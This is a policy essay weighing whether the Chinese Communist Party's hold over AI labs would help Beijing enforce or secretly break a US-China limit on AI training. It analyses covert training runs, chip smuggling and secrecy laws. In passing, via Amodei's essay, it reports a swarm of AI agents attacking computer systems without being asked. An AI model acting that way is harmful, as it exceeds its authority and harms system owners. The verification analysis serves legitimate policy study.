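# Party control over Chinese AI labs: does it make limits on AI easier to enforce or easier to evade?

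## The firms, the promises and the question

The Chinese Communist Party has many ways of directing the private companies that build China's most advanced artificial intelligence. This now matters to foreign policy as well as Chinese politics, because officials, researchers and some AI companies are discussing whether the United States and China could agree to limit the most dangerous AI development. Such an agreement would rest on restraint pledges, which are promises by a government to limit some AI work, such as the size of training runs or certain kinds of research. If China made such a pledge, the Party's hold over the companies could help Beijing keep it, or break it without anyone abroad noticing. As of early December 2026, the two countries have no known binding agreement of this sort, so the argument is about the value of a hypothetical one.

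### The companies and the Party's levers

Seven Chinese developers matter most here. Four are big internet companies for which AI is one business among several. Jack Ma and a group of partners founded Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. Eddie Wu is its chief executive. Robin Li co-founded the search company Baidu and still leads it. Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, and later handed over the role of chief executive to a co-founder, Liang Rubo. Ma Huateng co-founded Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and still runs it.

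The rest are younger and do little besides AI. Liang Wenfeng, who also founded a quantitative hedge fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, the same year and heads it. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory around the computer scientist Tang Jie, and its chief executive is Zhang Peng.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all Chinese models are open source. Foreigners can therefore download and study the finished models, but this doesn't show them how the models were trained, or any model a company keeps to itself.

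The Party and the state reach these firms by several routes:

- A Party committee is the Party's organisation inside a company, made up of employees who are members.
- A golden share (officially a "special management share") is a small state shareholding, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto.
- State capital is investment by government funds and state-owned companies.
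- Under the filing system, regulators assess and register AI services before the public can use them.
- Officials can withhold licences, refuse permission to travel abroad and block or unwind investments.
- State telecoms companies and national computing centres own part of the country's compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models.

### Enforcement, verification and two sorts of breach

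Enforcement means a government making the firms and agencies under it keep its promise, and verification means the other party to the agreement finding out whether they do. A government can be excellent at enforcement and still give outsiders no way to check, so firm control over its companies doesn't necessarily make it a reliable partner.

Cheating can be a breach by a firm, in which a company does forbidden work against its own government's wishes, or a breach by the state, in which a government orders, funds or knowingly tolerates such work. Either may be a covert project, meaning an AI development effort hidden from the other parties.

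Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (an invented figure). An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a unit of compute, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A run at the cap would take roughly 290,000 H100s 100 days.

A Chinese company that is losing customers to a rival might decide to go over the cap. Beijing would want the run stopped, and Party and state control would help in several ways. Members of the company's Party committee may hear of the plan and report it. The regulator can refuse to register the model, and if the company rents its machines from a state-owned operator, the operator can cut them off.

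If the leadership itself wanted the model, the committee members would keep their colleagues quiet, the regulator would ask no questions, and the state operator would supply chips under another project's name. The same controls would work as well as before, but they would help break the limit.

Washington cannot see inside the company, whether the company is disobeying Beijing or following its orders. If it is disobeying, Washington can rely on Beijing's interest in catching it. If Beijing ordered the run, American officials must find it themselves, through inspectors, satellite pictures, records of chip purchases or people willing to talk, while the Chinese government works to hide it. Party control over firms therefore directly affects enforcement, but it does not by itself help verification, and may harm it if it frightens people who would otherwise speak.

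Even the benefit to enforcement is less certain than it looks, because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A superior (the principal) has difficulty getting subordinates (the agents) to follow orders when they have their own interests and better information. Both conditions are needed, because a subordinate who shares the superior's goals doesn't need watching, and one who is fully observed will find it hard to disobey. Chinese AI plausibly meets both. Engineers know how large their training run is, while an official in Beijing knows what the company reports. The company wants a better model, and a city government that has invested in it may care more about growth than about scrutinising the company. Orders from the centre often pass down through ministries, provinces and cities, each acting as an agent to the level above and a principal to the level below.

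The principal-agent problem also makes the two sorts of breach harder to tell apart. If a city funds a forbidden training run without the national leadership's knowledge, part of the state has paid for the breach, yet Beijing has an enforcement problem. A leadership that did order the run could blame a disobedient company, and outsiders who take the principal-agent problem seriously could not dismiss that excuse without considering it.

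### What China has promised

China has promised very little that would apply to the training run in the example. Its best-known AI pledge to the United States dates from November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University and a contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), regards this as a clear red line and a foundation for further agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander give it less weight. They write that it was not a formal agreement, that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If they are right, the statement is poor evidence of how either country would behave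 under a limit that required it to give something up.

A broader military pledge followed in November 2026, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account on his return, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he left the pledge's scope unclear. He first said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then described a rule covering only "major" operations, which would leave a great deal out. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Both pledges cover only how armed forces use AI, so they leave developers free to build what they like.

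Chinese companies have made voluntary promises that apply more directly to how they develop models. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its developer cannot keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments on matters such as safety testing and transparency. Both sets leave much of the judgement to the companies. Neither caps the size of a training run or imposes a penalty on a company that breaks its promises.

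### The talks with Washington

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation drifted into politics and trade. After Trump returned to office, the two governments said at Busan in 2025 that they would keep cooperating on AI, but their dialogue restarted only in 2026.

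On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. This prompted a new dialogue between the United States and China, which Trump and Xi agreed to when they met in Beijing the following month. Bessent described its purpose as keeping such models away from "nonstate actors", an aim the two governments could share without limiting themselves.

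American specialists disagreed about how much more to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for agreed red lines and a mechanism for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking too much. They proposed that technical experts meet regularly to discuss testing and reducing risks, without bargaining or aiming for a treaty. Events since then have been much closer to their proposal.

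The most prominent call for something stronger came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued in September that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he did not propose to halt training. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

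That condition makes verification central to any deal with China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise it. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao had argued only months earlier for more US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety.

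Xiang's complaint has some merit, since a country that expects a slowdown to leave it further behind has less reason to comply. But Amodei's point about checking compliance would still hold even if Washington sold China every chip it wanted. Both presidents rebuffed the American technology industry's calls to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

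They settled for a smaller measure, an alert system for AI incidents. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. The Chinese commerce ministry later described an exchange at that month's trade talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the presidents agreed to the alert channel and to another round of dialogue in November. AI is seventh of the eight results in the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

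The White House called the new forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It included a common definition of serious risk and rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should follow if it fails to. Such rules would go further than anything the two countries have agreed so far, but they would still rely on each government to report on itself, so they would do little to guard against a breach by the state.

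By 10 November Bessent was promising an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the military pledge but did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). That same week the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

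It is not clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption in the article still described the round as set for that month, and no outcome is publicly known. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

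## The case that Party control makes limits enforceable

When a government promises to limit AI, companies have to do most of the complying. The case for treating Party control as an asset begins there. Put as strongly as possible, it runs like this:

1. A restraint pledge fails if the companies able to break it ignore it.
2. Beijing can reach a company's leaders, money, licences and staff without passing a new law or winning a court case.
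3. Companies know this, so most of them comply before anyone forces them to.
4. Once the leadership decides on a limit, therefore, compliance inside China will follow quickly.

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California who wrote a book on how China regulates its technology companies, comes closest. In *China's Tech Tightrope*, an early 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she describes companies that are afraid to fight the government and officials who follow signals from one man. But she was talking mainly about consumer internet businesses, and she thinks the system alternates between neglect and overreaction.

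Campaigners for an AI treaty mostly assume that Beijing could make Chinese companies comply. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that each country may be unwilling to regulate AI because it fears giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty would solve this. That argument depends on governments being able to regulate their companies when they want to. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, proposes that Trump strike a deal with China to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His plan relies on a shared fear of the technology, backed by American threats of cyberattack on data centres that break the deal, and makes no use of the Party's authority over Chinese companies.

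Chinese officials and academics don't offer that authority as a guarantee either. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, collects their statements. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said in 2023 that mankind needed the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Commentary from Fudan University on the May summit expresses hope for a shared understanding of "bottom lines". These statements show some interest in limits, but they don't explain how Beijing would make its companies obey them. The omission may be diplomatic, because an official who advertised the Party's control over private firms would confirm what foreign governments already suspect about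 Huawei and TikTok.

### Why company obedience matters, and how much

American policy towards China shows how companies can frustrate a government. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says that administrations of both parties used tariffs and export controls to try to pull American firms out of China, and that most firms "reroute rather than retreat". The companies had their own interests, and a limit on training runs would give Chinese developers a similar motive to look for a way round it.

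However, a company acting alone may not be the main danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the major AI projects of the future will involve states, and names well-resourced nation-states as the primary threat to an agreement. If that is right, making companies comply would remove only the smaller risk. The size of each risk depends largely on who funds and directs China's largest training runs when a limit takes effect. For now, the leading developers are mostly private companies with commercial reasons to cheat, so enforcement against them would be useful.

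### Power that Beijing has but may not use

Zhang places governments on a spectrum according to how well companies can resist them. In the European Union, American technology companies almost always challenge the regulator's decisions in court, and occasionally win. She thinks business has the upper hand in the United States. China is at the other extreme, where regulators answer to the top leadership and companies "almost never ever directly confront the government".

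Beijing can also act on AI without first passing a comprehensive law. The government calls its approach *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, nimble", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Regulators write narrow rules for particular problems and add to them as the technology changes.

The best evidence that this machinery could enforce a safety limit comes from censorship. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post about a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes how Chinese regulators already require developers to filter their training data and test their models extensively before release, against a list of 31 risks, to stop the models producing politically forbidden material. The post concludes that a state able to impose these requirements could also make companies write safety policies and test whether their models help people build biological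 weapons.

The strongest reply, which appears in the same post, is that Beijing hasn't done so. At the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy of the kind the post recommends. DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it released its V3.2 model for anyone to download. An anonymous source claimed that DeepSeek runs such tests privately, but the post puts the chance that it runs state-of-the-art ones at less than one in five. Beijing's power to command the companies doesn't mean it is willing to use that power, and here it didn't, even for a measure far less demanding than a cap on training.

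This also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting accounts of Chinese AI regulation. Zhang called it "really, really lax." Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society who worked in China for many years, said in mid-2026 that China regulates the industry more than Europe does. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the internet regulator had checked 700 or 800 models before release. The accounts may differ partly because they date from different times. But the rules Graylin lists mostly concern propaganda, labelling, deepfakes, addiction and harm to users, and a government can enforce such rules strictly while leaving companies free to build the most powerful model they can.

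Beijing has shown little sign of wanting to use its powers to slow developers down. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no such sign in July. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the government had backed away from stricter safety proposals, amid discussion in which failing to develop was called the greatest threat to security.

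But Beijing will sometimes accept slower progress for another goal. Graylin says it turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, to protect the market for Chinese chipmakers. By his account, Beijing valued independence more than reaching a benchmark a few months earlier. It made that sacrifice to strengthen China's position, whereas a restraint pledge might weaken it. Better evidence that Beijing is willing to limit AI would be an order that held back a model's abilities because they were dangerous, even though it set back a leading company.

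### Complying before the order comes

According to this argument, Chinese companies obey mainly because they foresee the consequences of disobeying, so regulators would not have to catch them. Zhang says officials constantly watch their superiors for political shifts, to the point that "signal is policy, you know, and the policy is signal". Companies have similar reasons to watch. Graylin adds that Chinese developers are liable for harm their models cause, which he thinks makes them police themselves.

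When Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it in compliance, and that this could bring "significant legal, financial and operational consequences" (filing quoted in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*). The warning is weak evidence of how Zhipu behaves, because companies selling shares routinely list anything that might go wrong.

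Foresight works best when a company knows what the leadership wants and expects to be caught if it does something else. Censorship meets both conditions because the Party's wishes are plain and anyone can test a chatbot by typing in a question. A cap on training would meet them less easily, since the current political signal is to advance and a company could train a model for its own use without submitting it for registration. Hajdari notes that even after a model is released, the review rules don't extend to later changes to it.

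Companies also misjudge how far they can go. Zhang describes how the ride-hailing firm Didi listed its shares in the United States against the internet regulator's wishes and came under investigation two days later. The punishment probably taught other companies to be careful, but a company might finish a dangerous training run before it was punished. The test of this part of the argument is whether companies also obey rules that cost them money and that officials cannot easily check. If they do, their obedience on censorship is a fair guide to how they would treat a cap.

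### Are a few large firms easier to govern?

People who make this argument often add that only a few companies can train the most advanced models, because training takes large data centres full of scarce chips, and that a government can watch a few companies more closely than hundreds. Hausenloy points out that such data centres can be tracked by their power consumption. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* adds that if the state brought Chinese developers together under its control, they might race each other less and have more time for safety work. The essay calls this effect relatively weak and warns that centralisation creates problems of its own.

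Chinese AI is less concentrated than the claim suggests. Graylin counts 10 or 12 developers near the frontier and a few dozen smaller ones. He says a food-delivery company surprised the industry with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained on 50,000 Huawei chips. He also says the government didn't know or care about DeepSeek, then a lab of about 100 people, until its models became famous.

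Whether such newcomers matter depends on how high the limit is. A cluster of 50,000 chips, even if each matched an H100, would need about 580 days to reach the invented cap of 10²⁷ operations, so officials could concentrate on the handful of companies with much larger clusters. If the cap were 10²⁶, the same cluster would reach it in about 58 days, and officials would have to watch the food-delivery company too. Better training methods also bring more companies within reach of a cap, because officials have to lower it to keep out the same abilities as developers learn to do more with less computation. Graylin thinks most recent gains have come from improvements other than scale.

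Counting the Chinese companies able to exceed a proposed cap would therefore be more informative than a general claim about concentration. But if there are only a few, the government may depend on them so heavily that it hesitates to punish them.

### A deal that one leader can make

The last part of the argument is that Party control lets China adopt limits quickly. Asked who belongs to China's top leadership, Zhang answered that "you can just think about it just one person". If Xi agreed to a limit, no opposition party could block it and no company could hold it up in court. China's legislature has a formal role in ratifying treaties, but the Party leadership decides the outcome. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Lawfare notes that courts, companies, journalists and local communities also help shape American AI policy.

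After the May summit, The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, imagined Trump and Xi using their personal power to make AI rules "that only they will be able to enforce in their own regions". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, expects something similar in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*. He predicts that the two governments will step in, then press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium on AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

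Even when China's leaders decide quickly, they can act too late, and their orders can take a long time to carry out. Zhang says that problems in China tend not to get the leadership's attention "until it is too late", and she worries that AI will be the next example. Central orders also face the principal-agent problem. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of one treaty proposal, describes how regulators could start by following the treaty, only for developers and local officials to work together to nudge them into adjusting or sidestepping its requirements. China has no independent regulator to resist that pressure. It would help to know how long companies and cities took to comply with earlier central orders that cost them money, and how many evaded those orders.

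The deeper objection is that a leader who can carry out a promise quickly, without courts or opponents in the way, can abandon it just as easily. A country giving something up in exchange for China's restraint wants to know that the restraint will last. Graylin gives a small example of how fast official views can change. He says the government reprimanded Liang Wenfeng for releasing such a good DeepSeek model to the public, but decided he should carry on once the world had responded warmly.

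These reversals follow a pattern. According to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), the Party tightens its control over technology when it feels strong and uses technology to drive growth when it feels vulnerable. If so, a limit on AI would be most likely to be reversed when the Party believed China was falling behind, which is also when the United States would most want the limit to hold.

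Defenders of an agreement can answer that a leader has no reason to withdraw a promise that serves him. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for US-China talks borrows from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country adopts a safety measure merely because the other does. In a quarrel with Washington, Beijing would be more likely to keep a measure it wanted anyway than one it had traded for a concession. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, arguing that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would "sincerely stick to a treaty, and sincerely help enforce it". Their argument appears on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*.

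On that view, Xi's beliefs about the danger matter more than how firmly he controls Alibaba or DeepSeek. The best test would be whether Beijing kept a limit that held back Chinese labs after an American company pulled ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares don't propose to rely on sincerity alone. They also want monitoring and, if necessary, military force against a country determined to press ahead.

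## The case that Party control makes cheating easier to hide

A leader with no courts or opponents in his way can also sign a promise that he doesn't mean to keep. That possibility drives the opposite argument, which concerns breach by the state:

1. The body that would enforce a Chinese restraint pledge is the Party leadership, which also stands to gain if China breaks the pledge in secret.
2. The leadership controls the press, the courts, company records and company staff, through which a breach would normally come out.
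3. Companies cannot refuse secret work for the state.
4. Beijing could therefore stop training at the well-known commercial labs, let foreigners confirm it, and carry on elsewhere. A visible halt proves little.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) comes closest to making the whole case. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They write that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would make them, while Party members would make sure that Chinese companies disobeyed it. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down, since it is behind.

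Dodge and Hochberg infer this plan from China's interests and its record on trade agreements, but offer no direct evidence of it. One of their historical examples, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, also fits badly because, by their own account, the other countries knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better precedent for concealment. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

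Washington may now have fewer people like Pasechnik to rely on. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, writes in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that Beijing began dismantling America's network of intelligence sources in China about fifteen years ago. He concludes that the United States could not count on catching a violation. He also thinks elected officials who have backed an arms agreement are often reluctant to admit it is failing.

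The argument's last step, that a halt at China's AI companies would prove little, is its weakest. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and their rivals have most of China's best AI researchers and chips, the state would need the same people and machines to carry on, so a halt at those companies would mean a good deal. It would prove little only if the state already had a comparable effort elsewhere, as some Americans claim, or could move the work without anyone noticing.

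### McGuire on why Beijing would not comply

Chris McGuire gives the fullest account of Beijing's motives in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, then led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council.

He argues that China's AI policy responds mainly to the risk of falling further behind the United States, and much less to the risk that terrorists or criminals will misuse a model. He puts the gap at eight months, which China believes it can close. As long as it believes that, Beijing has little reason to accept a limit that would stop it from catching up.

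McGuire finds the same attitude in China's approach to arms control generally. Leading Chinese military strategists call it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders have also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons before that crisis, but in 1963 they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He takes the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva as a sign that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

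He concludes from this that China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints. If it did, he thinks the agreement would be impossible to verify and China would probably not abide by it.

McGuire has much better evidence for his first conclusion, that a country which is behind will resist limits, than for the others. China has repeatedly declined to join American-Russian nuclear arms control on the grounds that its arsenal is smaller, according to CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. But refusing an agreement is different from breaking one, and a government that expected to cheat easily would have less reason to refuse. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he gives no examples and doesn't explain why verification would be impossible. Party control over companies could be the reason, though he doesn't mention it.

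### A wider lead and narrower talks

McGuire sees three ways for Washington to change Beijing's calculation. It could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope for the best. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightened Chinese leaders as much as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Or it could widen its lead, which he calls the only responsible choice.

To widen the American lead, he would stop Chinese companies from buying American AI chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through other countries or using American equipment to make their own. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so he thinks tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Talks would continue in the meantime, but only about safety, not export controls.

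He believes that a frightened Beijing with no prospect of catching up would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. He thinks it would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect Washington's superior AI to help detect and punish cheating. This softens his claim that verification is impossible, although he doesn't explain how a better model would find a hidden training run.

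The plan depends on Chinese leaders giving up hope of closing the gap. If they expected their own chipmakers to close it eventually, a wider American lead would give them more reason to cheat. It's also unclear why Washington would accept limits once it was two years ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a different use of pressure. It argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual one. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council, doubts that pressure works at all. According to The Wire China, he came back from a visit to China arguing that the chip controls had failed and that the two countries needed a safety agreement.

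Witnesses before Congress have taken a similar view of the Party's aims, though not all of them reject a deal. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and does not seek coexistence. He also said that China's policy of military-civil fusion channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. If so, a halt at commercial labs would leave open what the armed forces were doing with the models they already had. Chhabra was discussing export controls, though, not whether China would cheat on a treaty. He is also head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

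Mark Beall (2025) told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted America to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but was open to a narrow dialogue, and perhaps a deal, if the two countries could put suitable verification in place.

### What Chinese law demands of companies and staff

To carry out the forbidden training run from the earlier example, the leadership would have to classify the project, get a company to help and keep the staff quiet. Chinese law helps it a great deal, although its power to conscript a company is less clear than the third step of the argument implies.

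The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) allows information about science and technology to be classified as a state secret, and requires every company and citizen to guard state secrets. A Party body under the central leadership decides what counts as a secret, who may disclose it and when, according to *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

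Classifying the run would bring a long list of duties, which appear in the Chinese text published by NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows China's legislature:

- A company needs official approval and a secrecy qualification for some kinds of classified work, such as weapons research. The agency that hires it must sign a confidentiality agreement with it.
- Staff must pass a vetting that covers their political qualities, and sign a secrecy undertaking. They need permission to travel abroad, and their duty of silence continues after they leave the job.
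- Any citizen who discovers a leak must try to contain it and report it.
- Internet companies must stop a suspected leak from spreading, keep the records, tell the authorities and delete the material when ordered to.

Penalties run from workplace discipline to criminal prosecution.

People may keep quiet about unclassified matters too. The same law protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. WilmerHale considers the term unclear and expects it to encourage self-censorship, particularly after police raided several international consulting and due diligence firms in 2023. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, however, describes most of the 2024 changes as updates for new technology and newer laws. If WilmerHale is right, foreigners would lose some of the ordinary commercial research that might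 reveal an unexplained order for chips.

The Counter-espionage Law of 2014 also requires companies and other organisations to prevent and stop espionage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government agency, warned businesses that a 2023 revision had widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security. An engineer who showed a foreign journalist a data centre's electricity bill could be taking a serious risk, even if the bill was not classified.

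Critics most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Intelligence officers may enter restricted premises, question people, examine files and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

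Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, found nothing in the law that explicitly lets anyone refuse a demand for help, and no procedure for suspending an improper one. A company can complain, but perhaps only to the agency that made the demand. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, but they kept "organizations", and Tanner doubted that the change would give companies much relief.

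The duty to assist intelligence work does not obviously cover training a general-purpose model. But the law never defines intelligence, and Tanner points out that it ties the term to an idea of national security broad enough to include almost any subject. The National Security Law of 2015 goes further by requiring organisations to give "necessary support and assistance", in China Justice Observer's translation, to the relevant military bodies as well as to the police and security services. An army unit that wanted a model for hacking could therefore cite a legal duty, while a ministry that wanted a better scientific model would have a weaker claim and might pay for it instead.

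### Other governments keep secrets too

Every major state can classify research, vet the people who do it and punish them for disclosing it. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage*, a 2017 briefing, describes the law as partly an attempt to catch up with structures that other countries built decades ago. The United States has classified programmes too, and can order companies to hand over information in secret. Tanner's comparison suggests that the larger difference is what happens after such an order, since American companies and foundations have challenged theirs in federal court.

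This reply counters the suggestion that only China could cheat, but it doesn't make a Chinese pledge any easier to check. It gives Beijing a reason to demand proof from Washington too.

### The chips, electricity and people a hidden project needs

Secrecy laws can silence staff, but a large training run still needs electricity and chips. The 100-day run in the earlier example would use 290,000 H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Chhabra says that China meaningfully lags the United States only in compute, so the chips would probably have to be diverted from other work. As a result, leading companies might release new models late, or cloud providers might have less capacity to sell.

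Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody can inspect AI in this way, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change. That is a good objection to a rule about how people use models, but a weaker one to a cap on training, because training requires a large number of chips before there is any model to use. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to restrict China's access to hardware, which assumes that governments can keep some track of it.

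Smuggling and cloud access cases show that chips are poorly tracked. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips would be useful for a covert project because they don't appear in accurate records. The state could also hide a training run among legitimate ones, or use a tenth of the chips and train for 1,000 days, though the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

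Researchers are also hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals. A similar silence from well-known Chinese AI researchers would attract attention, but it would be weaker evidence of a secret project because AI companies already keep much of their best work to themselves.

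The need for chips, power and people therefore protects an agreement best against very large training runs. It is much less protection against small experiments in making training more efficient, which a few dozen people could carry out on machines they already had.

### Opening companies by order

A government that can order a company to keep secrets can also order it to admit foreign inspectors. The state secrets law allows this, because it provides for lawful disclosure and for giving secrets to foreign organisations under state rules. If WilmerHale is right about who decides, the Party could authorise inspections of every leading developer without asking a court or the companies' shareholders.

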